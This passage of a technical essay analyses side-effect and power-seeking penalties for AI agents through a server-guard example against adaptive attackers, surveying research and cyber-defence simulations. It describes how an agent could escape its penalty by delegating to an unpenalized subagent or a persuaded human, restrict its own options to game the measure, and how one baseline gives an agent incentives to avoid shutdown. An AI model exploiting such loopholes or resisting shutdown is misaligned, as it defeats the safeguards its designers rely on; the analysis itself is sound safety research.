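A measure that penalizes only losses of ability passes the same test. In Armstrong's example, the agent gives its only pair of legs to the subagent. If the subagent is independent, the agent can no longer get the red button pressed and is penalized for the loss. The agent can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys it, but then it keeps the ability that the measure was meant to preserve. A measure that penalizes all changes imposes both sets of conditions, but Armstrong still finds designs that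 satisfy them, such as an obedient subagent that stays just far enough from the button.

The stepwise baseline without rollouts is weaker, even with a losses-only measure. The noop never incurs a penalty, so once the subagent is running, the agent can keep taking the noop while the subagent acts without restriction. Only building it could incur a penalty, and Armstrong avoids that by programming the subagent to wait two turns. Inaction rollouts restore some restrictions because the agent does nothing in both the simulated future and the real one, so the subagent cannot behave well in one and badly in the other.

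Armstrong's examples contain no attacker, but the argument can apply to a defender. The guard with ten auxiliary goals, described earlier, controls four machines and would incur a penalty of about 1.5λ for taking an administrator account in an emergency. If it instead starts a separate program that takes the account and follows nobody's instructions, that program controls the other six machines. The guard still controls four, as it would after a noop, so its penalty is zero.

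Delegating doesn't remove a penalty on the outcome, though. Under the initial inaction baseline, an all-changes measure with an auxiliary goal for the server still penalizes the guard when the server survives, whichever program saved it. By delegating, the guard can avoid the part of the penalty meant to stop it from accumulating power, but not the part that discourages the rescue. The guard also can't recall the program it delegated to if that program starts cutting off customers. With a losses-only measure, the guard could take the account itself without penalty, so it would have no reason to delegate.

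The second system could also be a human, since, as Naiff and Goel note, an agent could persuade a human to act for it. One commenter on Armstrong's post attributed the loophole to the penalty's failure to distinguish humans from subagents. The commenter considered removing the noop comparison from the AUP formula, but that would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

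### Holtman and Turner on other players

Commenters on Vika's post disagreed about whether a penalty on the agent's own power is enough. Koen Holtman, who has worked on loss-of-options penalties, doubted that a general penalty could rank driving over a human, some pigeons or some cats as people would. Turner replied that he wants such penalties to stop catastrophic power-seeking and to prevent ordinary side effects, like breaking vases. He agreed that fully preventing side effects would require some knowledge of what people value. He did not think stopping power-seeking would require this, and he considered power-seeking the more urgent problem.

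Holtman accepted that agents tend to seek power, but he thought this becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two power-seeking parties, whose goals are not fully aligned, interact in the same environment. He therefore wanted models with at least two players. Turner answered that the minimal design "involves just having the AI not gain much power for itself", though he was also studying power among several players.

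Turner has a good case if the danger comes from the AI. An AI that never gains much power cannot be the one that takes over, and its designers can limit its power without modeling everybody else. But during an attack, the danger comes from somebody else. A guard can keep its own power low while an attacker takes one server after another. The guarded-server example cannot represent the attacker's power, because it gives the attacker no actions and models the attack only as a transition from I to D.

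Holtman also made clear that he meant the model researchers use to study the AI more than the model inside it. In his own work, he had needed extra machinery to define one party's control over another, although the agent's reward function did not need it. The example of the guard with the separate program supports his point. The guard's penalty is zero, and only a researcher who also counts the program's six machines will see a problem. But a two-player model does not determine how much each player's options should count, so a designer who wants to include them in the reward has to decide.

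### Rewarding the agent for what others can do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's prospects directly into the agent's reward. At the last step, when the agent reaches a final state s′, it receives

α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′), summed over all value functions V

Each V gives the total reward someone else can expect from s′ onward, and P(V) is the probability of that value function. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's expected reward, respectively.

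In one experiment, two agents in a workshop both needed the only key. When the first agent gave no weight to the second, it left with the key and the second agent scored −123. With a weight above about 0.011, the first agent took one extra step to return the key, and the second agent's score rose to −33. Because the agents acted at the same time, this version used the other agent's rewards instead of its value functions.

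Another example in the paper comes close to a defence. A garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. When the owner's loss counts tenfold, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer path. The agent also weighs the third agent's extra steps, but they are too few to outweigh the owner's benefit.

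*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adds a term for others to its stepwise, losses-only penalty. This term takes the penalty's Q-values, which the agent learned for random goals, and applies them from the other person's position:

R_emp = the average over i of Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, noop)

It is positive when the agent's action would improve the prospects of somebody in that position. The agent can judge this because it has experienced the same trap.

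The experiments involve people trapped in vats, whom the agent can free only by smashing the vat. *Considerate Self-imagination* reports these rates for two of the environments:

| Reward | People rescued, vat on the agent's route | People rescued, detour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| Task and penalty | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Task, penalty and term for others | 0.998 | 0.998 |

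In the first column, a side-effect penalty prevented a rescue. An agent rewarded only for its task smashed the vat as a shortcut and freed the person by accident. With the penalty, it left the vat whole and the person inside. A losses-only measure penalizes a rescue that breaks something, just as it penalizes a guard for sealing a server. The penalty was still useful when nobody was trapped. In the basic environment, an agent with the task reward and the term for others, but no penalty, smashed nearly every vat, while an agent with all three left 99.2% of them intact.

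Tests on language-model agents provide some evidence about penalizing harm to others directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on favours that harm an absent team. Among the favours set up as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

Yang and colleagues measure other people's losses as a drop in "empowerment", the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. They trained assistants to help one user, then compared a bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted randomly. The bystander's empowerment was lower in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The 96% came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three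 steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise.

They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. None of these experiments included an attacker, and the bystanders did not adapt to the assistant.

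### Counting the attacker's options too

If a measure counts everybody's prospects, locking out the attacker counts as harm to the attacker. How much this matters depends on how the measure combines people's values. Suppose n customers each get 1 if the server survives and 0 if it does not, and the attacker gets the reverse. All of their value functions are equally likely. The rules from *Be Considerate* then give these values, before multiplying by the caring coefficient and, for the sums, dividing by the number of people:

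| Rule | Stand by | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all values | 1 | n |
| Value for the worst-off person | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, with no credit for improving on the starting state | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, leaving out the attacker | 0 | n |

With the plain sum, the guard blocks if there are at least two customers. But an attacker who valued the destruction at more than n would outweigh them all, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may have very different scales. If only the worst-off person counts, the guard is indifferent, because somebody ends up with 0 whether or not it blocks.

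The third rule counts only losses, with the starting state as its baseline, and here it favours the attacker. The values describe what people can expect once the guard stops acting. In state I the attack is about to succeed, so the attacker's starting value is 1 and each customer's is 0. Blocking the attack counts as a loss for the attacker, and the guard gets no credit for what the customers gain.

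Another odd result is that the version of empowerment Yang and colleagues use, which is based on the person's actual behaviour, counts locking out a wavering attacker as a larger loss than locking out a determined one. If the attacker in state I attacks with probability q, his empowerment for that step is 1 bit at q = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at q = 0.9, and zero if he always attacks.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give less weight to people who are already powerful. Roughly, a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has a power of log₂ k. They combine the power I_h of each person h as

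P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h), summed over all people h

where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. They argue that this would lead an AI to protect people from disempowerment, and they leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

With ξ = 1, suppose an attack reduces one customer's attainable goals from 4 to 1, while blocking it reduces the attacker's from 8 to 4. P is 1 if the guard blocks and about −0.17 if it stands by, so it should block. Now suppose the attack would reduce the customer's goals only from 16 to 8, while blocking it would reduce a weak attacker's from 2 to 1. P is then about −0.09 if the guard blocks and 0.68 if it stands by. The guard should let the attack succeed, because the formula gives more weight to losses by whoever has less power, regardless of who is in the wrong.

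A designer could leave the attacker out of the calculation, as in the last row of the table. The guard would then have no reason to limit what it does to him, or to an innocent person it mistakes for him. A negative coefficient would be worse, because it would reward the guard for harming him. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately set the coefficients to harm others.

It may be better for the penalty to ignore one of the attacker's options and count the rest. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) describe a version that rewards the agent for leaving others able to start things they might want to do. Each possible activity has its own probability. If the designer sets the probability of "destroy the server" to zero, the guard can lock the attacker out without losing reward, but would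 lose reward for wiping the attacker's computers if that kept him from other activities. Someone would still have to list the illegitimate activities and distinguish the attacker's plan from that of an owner who wants to retire the server, since both end with the server destroyed.

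## An attacker that adapts to the penalty

Even if a designer decides which of the attacker's options to count, the attacker still chooses how to use them. If he knows how the guard's penalty works, he can plan around it. The standard formulas don't model this choice. Krakovna and colleagues draw the next state from p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the agent's action, and group other agents' actions with the forces of nature. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of rule, though they hoped the stepwise baseline would account for the responses of other agents "implicitly present in the environment". Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states this limit: "We neither assume nor model the presence of another agent."

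### Adding a second player

Write uₜ for the attacker's action and σ for his policy. In the two-player version, the next state depends on both actions:

sₜ₊₁ is drawn from p( · | sₜ, aₜ, uₜ), and uₜ from σ( · | sₜ)

If σ never changes, averaging over the attacker's actions gives back the one-player rule:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = Σᵤ σ(u | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u)

This works for a conveyor belt or a burglar who always tries the same door, but it fails when the attacker studies the guard first. His policy then depends on the guard's policy, which depends on the baseline and on λ. If the designer raises λ, the guard's policy changes, the attacker adjusts, and the averaged rule the guard learned in training is out of date.

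The starting-state baseline is a fixed record, so a second player doesn't affect it. Both inaction baselines require predicting what the attacker would do if the guard did nothing. For the initial inaction baseline, the guard must predict his whole course of action against a guard that has never acted. For the stepwise baseline without rollouts, it must predict only one move. If both players move at once, the attacker can't respond to a noop within the same step, so his move is the same in the actual world and in the baseline. Inaction rollouts make the prediction harder again, because the guard must predict how he would respond if it suddenly stopped acting.

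A guard that always blocks never sees how an attacker responds to a guard that does nothing. The attacker might suspect a trap and leave, or he might call in accomplices. The guard could find out by standing still during a real attack, but the attack might then succeed.

### The price of defence

Under either inaction baseline, standing by incurs no penalty in the guarded-server example. The guard therefore defends only if

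v > λ · d(B ; b)

where v is the task reward at stake, meaning how much more the guard earns by blocking than by standing by. The right-hand side is the price of defence. With an all-changes measure it is λ/3. (Under the initial inaction baseline, both sides are amounts per step.)

An attacker who knows this will choose targets worth less than λ/3 to the guard. Suppose a company has a hundred servers, each with its own three-state penalty and each worth 0.3λ. The guard defends none of them, which maximizes its reward, because defending them all would add about 33λ in penalties and save only 30λ. But the penalty is only a training device, so the company loses a hundred servers to avoid a penalty that would not have harmed it.

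The attacker doesn't need to know λ in advance. If he can rank the servers by their value to the guard, he can attack one in the middle, see whether the guard responds, and move up or down the ranking. With a hundred servers of different values, he can find the threshold in about seven attempts.

The attacker may also be able to divide a valuable target. A database worth 2λ is worth defending, because the penalty for a block is only λ/3. But if he encrypts it in ten parts worth 0.2λ each, and the guard needs a separate block for each part, the guard won't block any of them. This only works if no single block can stop the whole series. If one can, a guard that plans ahead compares 2λ with λ/3 and blocks at once.

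A losses-only measure removes these easy targets as long as the guard can still destroy the server after saving it, because defending it then incurs no penalty. The starting-state baseline also removes them, but it lets the attacker distract the guard. The guard will give up as much as λ/3 of task reward to save a server that its task doesn't need, so the attacker can draw it away from its work by staging threats against worthless machines.

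### Attackers who come back

Suppose an ordinary block stops only the current attack, and each new attack presents the guard with the same three-state choice again. Sealing the server would shut the attacker out for good. Using the earlier deviations for a block with and without a seal, the penalties for n attacks are:

| Baseline and measure | Repel all n attacks | Seal the server at the first attack |
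|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, all-changes | nλ/3 | 2λ/3 |
| Stepwise, losses-only | 0 | λ/3 |
| Initial inaction, all-changes | λ/3 per step | 2λ/3 per step |
| Initial inaction, losses-only | 0 | λ/3 per step |

In the first row, ignoring discounting, the two defences incur the same total penalty over two attacks, and sealing incurs less over three or more. If the attacker returns with probability q each time the guard repels him, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − q), so sealing has the lower expected penalty when q is above one half.

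Persistence therefore raises the penalty for defending. The guard will protect a server worth λ/2 from an attacker who strikes once, because the penalty for doing so is λ/3. If the attacker convinces the guard that he will return even once, whether or not he would, the lowest penalty for defending the server is 2λ/3, and the guard gives it up at the start.

A guard that assumes every attack is the last makes the opposite mistake. It incurs a penalty of λ/3 each time it repels an attack on the server, and by the second attack the total penalty exceeds the server's value. If each attempt takes little effort, the attacker can keep attacking indefinitely.

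If the server is worth more than 2λ/3, expecting a third attack makes the guard choose the permanent seal over the mild measure, even though the designer added the penalty to keep its effects small. If the seal also keeps out customers or security updates, that may satisfy an attacker who wants to disrupt the service. In the other three rows, the guard never prefers the seal, however often the attacker returns. Under the initial inaction baseline, this is because the comparison world lost its server in the first attack, so later attacks don't change it.

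### Attacks that were only likely

A guard usually has to act before it is sure. Suppose it believes an attack will succeed with probability p, and it averages over both outcomes of the noop. The expected benefit of blocking is pv. Under the stepwise baseline, the guard then blocks only if v exceeds λ/(3p) with an all-changes measure, or λ(1 − p)/(3p) with a losses-only measure:

| Guard's estimate of p | All-changes: v must exceed | Losses-only: v must exceed |
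|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37λ | 0.04λ |
| 0.5 | 0.67λ | 0.33λ |
| 0.1 | 3.33λ | 3λ |

Any guard should care less about unlikely attacks, but here the attacker controls much of the evidence about how likely an attack is. If he can make an attack look 10% likely instead of 90% likely, he raises the guard's threshold for acting ninefold with an all-changes measure and about eightyfold with a losses-only one. A losses-only guard therefore acts readily against an obvious attack, but is also the guard against which stealth helps the attacker most.

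In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue against averaging. They give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. They therefore want to compare the agent's effects with the specific counterfactual, meaning what would have happened on this occasion. In a simulator, one could do this by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates its chance events.

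Under the initial inaction baseline, this removes the weak motive to interfere that random attacks otherwise give a guard. For a guard that blocks, the penalty under a losses-only measure would be zero if the attack was going to succeed and λ/3 if it was a false alarm, while under an all-changes measure it is λ/3 in both cases. The losses-only result seems fair to the guard, but it doesn't change the guard's decision, because the expected penalty before the event is still λ(1 − p)/3.

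Someone also has to find out which case it was, and a successful block destroys most of the evidence. Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to implement their proposal outside simulated environments. An attacker who reacts to the guard adds a difficulty missing from their example, because a random seed fixes chance events but not decisions. If someone reran the same day with an idle guard, the attacker could see that it was idle and choose differently, so the rerun would have to fix his policy as well as the seed. That is possible with a scripted attacker, but with a human one the guard has only its estimate of p, and so must use the average that Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid.

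### When every action changes the attack

Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in environments that are highly sensitive to the agent's actions. If a small action changes everything that follows, every action gets a large penalty. The agent then does nothing unless λ is small, but a small λ may make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. They distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which many tasks require, from atypical ones, such as discharging a weapon. Sensitivity to atypical actions matters less, since the agent can usually do its job without them.

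When an attacker reacts to what the guard does, even routine actions can change what happens to the network. Suppose the guard has ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if a particular server survives. The attacker is about to destroy server 3, but will switch to server 7 if he notices a routine scan. With inaction rollouts and an all-changes measure, the scan changes two goals, so its deviation is 2/10. Blocking the attack would save one server, for a deviation of 1/10. The scan therefore gets twice the penalty that blocking the attack does, even though it doesn't change the number of servers lost. Under a losses-only measure, the scan has a deviation of 1/10 and blocking the attack has none.

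The attacker could create this dependence on purpose. For example, he might threaten to attack the payroll system if anyone scans the network. Scanning then carries a penalty even if the guard's task has nothing to do with payroll. The threat works only on a guard that can predict his response. This fits Lindner and colleagues' observation that an agent's incentive to do nothing grows as it gets better at predicting detailed consequences. They don't recommend limiting that ability, because the agent also needs it to avoid side effects.

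Describing the world more coarsely helps in the first case. If the goals depend only on how many servers survive, switching from server 3 to server 7 changes nothing. A coarser description doesn't help against the payroll threat, where the scan adds a loss that would not otherwise occur. Lindner and colleagues also point out that if a more advanced agent can change its own description of the world, designers may not control how coarse it is.

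### Giving up an option to lower the penalty

Armstrong's objection that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time is also relevant here. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. For example, the earlier robot has to reach a blue button, and an all-changes measure might penalize it for getting closer to a red one. The robot never intended to turn towards the red button. If it can disable its ability to do so for a while, it incurs one small penalty and then takes the short route past that button without further penalty.

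A guard could do the same. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to shut down the whole network, which is worth 0.9ᵏ when the guard is k steps away from being able to do it. To repair a server, the guard has to log in to a central console, which takes four moves and brings it from seven steps away to three. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the total deviation is

0.9³ − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.25

Now suppose the guard first locks itself out of the shutdown command, so that the earliest possible shutdown is eight steps away. The deviation for the lock is

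0.9⁷ − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.05

The lock then runs down at the same rate whether the guard moves or waits. The four moves no longer affect how soon it could shut the network down, so they add no penalty. The guard would give up as much as 0.2λ of task reward to have the lock.

An attacker could exploit this by waiting for the lock and then launching an attack that only a shutdown would stop. A guard that assumes a fixed attacker would consider the lock harmless because it had no plan to use the shutdown command, even though that command may have been what deterred the attacker. The attacker could also impose the lock himself. The lock would then be in the baseline as well, so the guard would avoid the full 0.25λ penalty and have a motive to let him revoke its emergency powers.

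Recording the lock in the state technically removes the inconsistency, because AUP's penalty then depends only on the state and the action, like any ordinary reward, and the agent's preferences don't conflict over time. But the guard still chooses the lock, so the weakness remains. A losses-only measure removes the weakness in this example, because it penalizes the lock and lets the guard approach the console without penalty.

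### Repair charges in simulated networks

Nobody seems to have published a test of AUP or relative reachability against an opponent that reacts to the penalty. The nearest evidence comes from simulated network defence, where some reward functions penalise a defender for disruptive repairs. Much of this work uses CybORG, a simulator of attacks on computer networks, and the CAGE Challenges, a series of competitions built on it.

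The penalty for restoring a machine is fixed and involves no baseline, but it creates the same kind of threshold. In the second challenge, CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points per turn for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, according to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025). The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a machine, to represent the disruption. Counting only these direct penalties, restoring a user machine is worthwhile if the breach would otherwise last more than ten turns.

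Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, suspected that this equivalence biases defenders towards protecting servers and neglecting the user machines the attacker has to pass through. Defenders trained on the standard reward made about 86 restorations per 100-step episode, 57 of them on machines in the enterprise subnet and 16 on user machines. Another group received 1 point for each step in which they held the attacker at the entry point, with no penalty for restorations. They made 66 restorations per episode, 63 of them on user machines.

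There were fewer repairs without the charge, but the two rewards differ in almost everything else, so the charge may not be responsible. Against the second group, the attacker gained high-level access to enterprise machines less often (1.3 times per episode instead of 21.8) but disrupted the operational server more often (0.28 times instead of 0.03).

Bates and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. Two of their rewards there subtract 1 point for each compromised machine, and one of the two also charges 0.5 for restoring a machine and 0.25 for placing a decoy. The charges changed what the defenders did, most of all when the defender moved first:

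| Order of moves | Restorations per 100 steps, no charge | Restorations, with charge | Decoys, no charge | Decoys, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 88 | 81 | 12 | 19 |
| Defender first | 60 | 41 | 40 | 58 |
| Random | 89 | 81 | 11 | 18 |

The defenders replaced some uses of the action with the higher charge with the one that had the lower charge. This made little difference to security, with an average of 6.29 machines compromised without the charges and 6.21 with them. (The paper's breakdown by network size suggests that the charged defenders did worse, but it lists 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five, which must be an error.) With a second learning algorithm, the average rose from 3.80 to 5.44 under the charges, entirely because of the largest network. The effect of a charge on security may therefore depend on how the defender learns. *Reward Shaping for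 Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers, tested whether the relative size of the penalties matters, and Bates and colleagues call its results inconclusive.

CAGE 4 also puts ordinary users in the simulation. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the defenders lose points when those users can't use the network's resources. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that the simulator also deducts 1 point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. These deductions make up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders. KEEP's score differs from that of the other, H-MARL Expert, by 51 points, and about 40 of those come from how often each one orders restores.

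They then added a scripted supervisor that sees where the attacker has a foothold and orders a restoration there. With H-MARL Expert, the supervisor's orders recovered 21.7 points per episode but added 46.0 points in charges. Some orders went to agents still busy with an earlier action, and the simulator discards such orders but still charges for them. When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, its orders recovered 28.7 points and added 25.4 in charges, a net gain too small to distinguish from zero. These figures break down the scores of defenders that were already trained, so they can't show how a defender trained without the charge would behave.

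The charge matters much less when an attack does more damage. Waiting for a free agent improved KEEP's score by 25.3 points against the standard attacker, of which lower charges accounted for 11.9. Against a more destructive attacker, the improvement was 172.7 points, of which lower charges accounted for only 11.8. This is expected under the price-of-defence condition, because the charge stays the same while the reward at stake grows.

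All the attackers in these experiments follow fixed rules. The destructive attacker chooses its next action with different probabilities than the standard one and, unlike it, prefers machines it already controls. Those changes alone raised KEEP's average loss from 187 points to 1,116. Rice and colleagues set the values by hand and did not search for the most damaging ones, so an attacker that optimized against KEEP could probably cause larger losses.

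## Defaults other than doing nothing

Both inaction baselines compare the guard's world with one in which nobody defends the server. The guard therefore incurs no penalty for standing by, and an attacker can look for targets worth less than the penalty for defending them. A designer could instead use another comparison, such as a world in which the guard does its job. The comments on Vika's 2020 post about baselines raise the question of whether a baseline should play that role.

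### What happens and what should happen

The commenter Adam Shimi noted that the inaction baseline sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes what should not, as when the default is to run over a pedestrian. He asked whether the measure should rate the baseline as good or bad, so that an agent would be penalized for departing from a good default but not from a bad one. Vika answered that the baseline describes only what happens by default and serves to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid.

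Shimi replied that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Vika answered, as described earlier, that a death that would happen without the agent is not part of its impact. She also suggested that his intuition came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether his question would still arise without it. It does for a guard, because the guard's job is to stop attackers. "The attacker got in while the guard did nothing" is a complaint even though it contains no loaded verb.

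Shimi also proposed comparing both options with the current state. Hitting the pedestrian would then count as a bigger change than braking. In the guarded-server example, this baseline is I at the first step, so the penalty is λ/3 for blocking and 2λ/3 for standing by, as with the starting-state baseline. But this baseline changes whenever the state does. After a block the current state is B, so leaving the server alone carries no penalty and destroying it adds another λ/3. The guard therefore has a motive to defend the server, is penalised only once, and has no reason to undo the defence.

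Turner said he liked this baseline a lot and often came back to it, but that it gives an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown. An agent that is on, and could stay on, would incur a large penalty for letting someone switch it off. It would also resist harmless changes, as an agent with the starting-state baseline does.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many moral philosophers consider doing harm worse than allowing it, so that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out. The inaction baselines reflect an extreme version of this view, in which allowing harm incurs no penalty. Ordinary morality makes an exception for people with a duty to act, such as a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown.

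Formal definitions of harm can handle the exception through the choice of a default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, which whoever asks the question must choose. Write U for how well off she is, and U* for how well off she would have been under the default action. The harm is then

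h = the expected value of max(0, U* − U), given what actually happened

and an agent that wants to avoid harm maximizes U − λh. This has the same form as a losses-only penalty with a baseline, but it measures a person's welfare where relative reachability measures the agent's options.

In one case that Richens and colleagues describe, clinical guidelines require a treatment, but the doctor gives none and the patient dies. The default action is the treatment, so the doctor harmed the patient. If the treatment would have saved 60% of the patients who die without it, as in the paper's main example, the harm is 0.6. In another case, a bystander with no duty of care fails to treat the patient. The default is then no treatment, so the harm is zero, though Richens and colleagues add that failing to help may still be morally reprehensible.

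Whether a guard who stands by during an attack harms a customer depends on the default. Let the customer's welfare be 1 if the server survives and 0 if it does not. If the default is to do nothing, neither standing by nor blocking the attack harms the customer. If the default is to block, standing by does a harm of 1. Blocking would be the default for a program that the company runs as a guard, and doing nothing would be the default for a backup tool that happened to have the access needed to block. The two programs could have the same states, actions and consequences, so the difference in defaults has to come from somebody's decision about their duties.

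Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of welfare rather than a default action. An event harms a person if she ends up below that level and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The level can depend on custom, so a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter relies on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default and count this as a strength of the definition.

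This approach works poorly for a guard because the default is tied to the victim and so applies to everybody. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Unknown to her, Eve is waiting to rob Bob and would not have dared if he had been holding a club. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default is higher than Bob's welfare after the robbery. But then Alice has harmed him too, since her gift would have prevented the robbery. Similarly, any default under which the attacker harms the customers also implies that the backup tool harms them by not blocking the attack, unless the modeler leaves blocking out of the tool's possible actions.

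### Damage the attacker would have done

Under an inaction baseline, a guard can destroy a server without penalty if an attacker was about to destroy it anyway. Writers on harm call this the problem of preemption. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that it has mistaken for a rebel camp. The refugees were all about to be killed by the rebels anyway, but the drone still seems to have harmed them.

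Both papers solve the problem by holding part of what actually happened fixed. If the guard destroys the server first, then the attacker in fact does not destroy it. Keep that fact and replace the guard's action with a noop, and the server survives. Used as a baseline for relative reachability, this comparison gives the following deviations at the first step, under either a losses-only or an all-changes measure:

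| Guard's action | What the attacker in fact does | Baseline | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands by | destroys the server | D | 0 |
| Blocks | fails | I | 1/3 |
| Destroys the server | arrives too late | I | 2/3 |

The guard can no longer do damage without a penalty. With a losses-only measure, though, it now receives a penalty of λ/3 for a block that used to carry none, because its baseline no longer contains a successful attack.

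A general rule also can't determine which facts to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues compare two stories. In the first, a thief steals one dollar from Bob just before a better thief would have taken two. In the second, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob but that Alice did not harm the captive. To reach both judgments, they have to ignore the robbery the thief prevented but count the torture Alice prevented. The causal models of the two stories differ only in their labels, so which facts to hold fixed depends on what the labels mean.

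Defences that do damage themselves raise the same question. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option, the car did strictly harm him. Similarly, if a guard takes a server offline for a day to save it, whether it strictly harmed the customers depends on whether it could have called an administrator in time.

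### Blocking as the default

Where inaction is unsafe, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy to use as the baseline, though this can take a long time and is not always feasible. In the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, the baseline policy represents what happens by default "rather than a safe course of action", though the mathematics works with either kind of baseline.

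If the default in the guarded-server example is to block, the baseline after the first step is B. Blocking costs nothing, and standing by gives

RR(D ; B) = (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3

The middle term is the intact server, which the guard has lost and the comparison world still has. An all-changes measure gives the same figure. It matters a little whether the default block also seals the server, so that the guard could no longer destroy it:

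| Default | Guard follows the default | Guard stands by, losses-only | Guard stands by, all-changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block, could still destroy the server | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Block and seal | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the last cell, the guard loses an intact server and gains access to the ruined one, which it could not have reached from behind the seal.

With blocking as the default, the guard will give up to λ/3 of task reward to defend the server, and it has no motive to smash the server afterwards, because the penalty for that would also be λ/3. When the attacker tries again at every step, an all-changes guard incurs a penalty of λ/2 for each block under the stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts. If the default is instead to keep blocking, the guard incurs no penalty for blocking and a penalty of λ/2 for its first lapse.

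A blocking default does not penalize a guard for failing to do the impossible. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who watches a soldier drown. One enemy sharpshooter would shoot the soldier if the officer attempted a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer does not. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer harmed the soldier, because the definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A blocking default gives the more natural answer that the officer did not harm him. Similarly, if a second attacker would have destroyed the server despite the block, the baseline is D and standing by incurs no penalty.

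Uncertain attacks show how much the default matters. Suppose that the attack succeeds with probability p, and that the guard uses losses-only relative reachability and averages over what happens if it stands by:

| Default | Penalty for blocking | Penalty for standing by |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | λ(1 − p)/3 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | λp/3 |

Changing the default from inaction to blocking shifts the difference between the penalties for blocking and waiting by λ/3 in favour of blocking, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.1, a guard with the inaction default incurs a penalty of 0.3λ for blocking on a weak suspicion. With the blocking default, it incurs no penalty for blocking and 0.033λ for waiting, so it will lock out nine harmless visitors for each attacker unless its task reward discourages this.

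Beckers and colleagues make a related objection to default actions in general. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that this zero is trivial, because no action is harmful compared with itself, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug did can compare with no treatment instead. That is a good answer for someone investigating a case afterwards, who can make several comparisons. But a reward function with a single baseline uses the same comparison every time, so if the baseline is blocking, a guard is never penalized for the customers that a routine block cuts off.

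### A weaker guard as the standard

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the noop in the stepwise baseline. It would help to encode "what should happen normally", and AUP would then improve on the simple policy instead of departing from inaction. Writing π₀(s) for the action that the simple policy takes in state s, the penalty becomes

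Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, π₀(s))|

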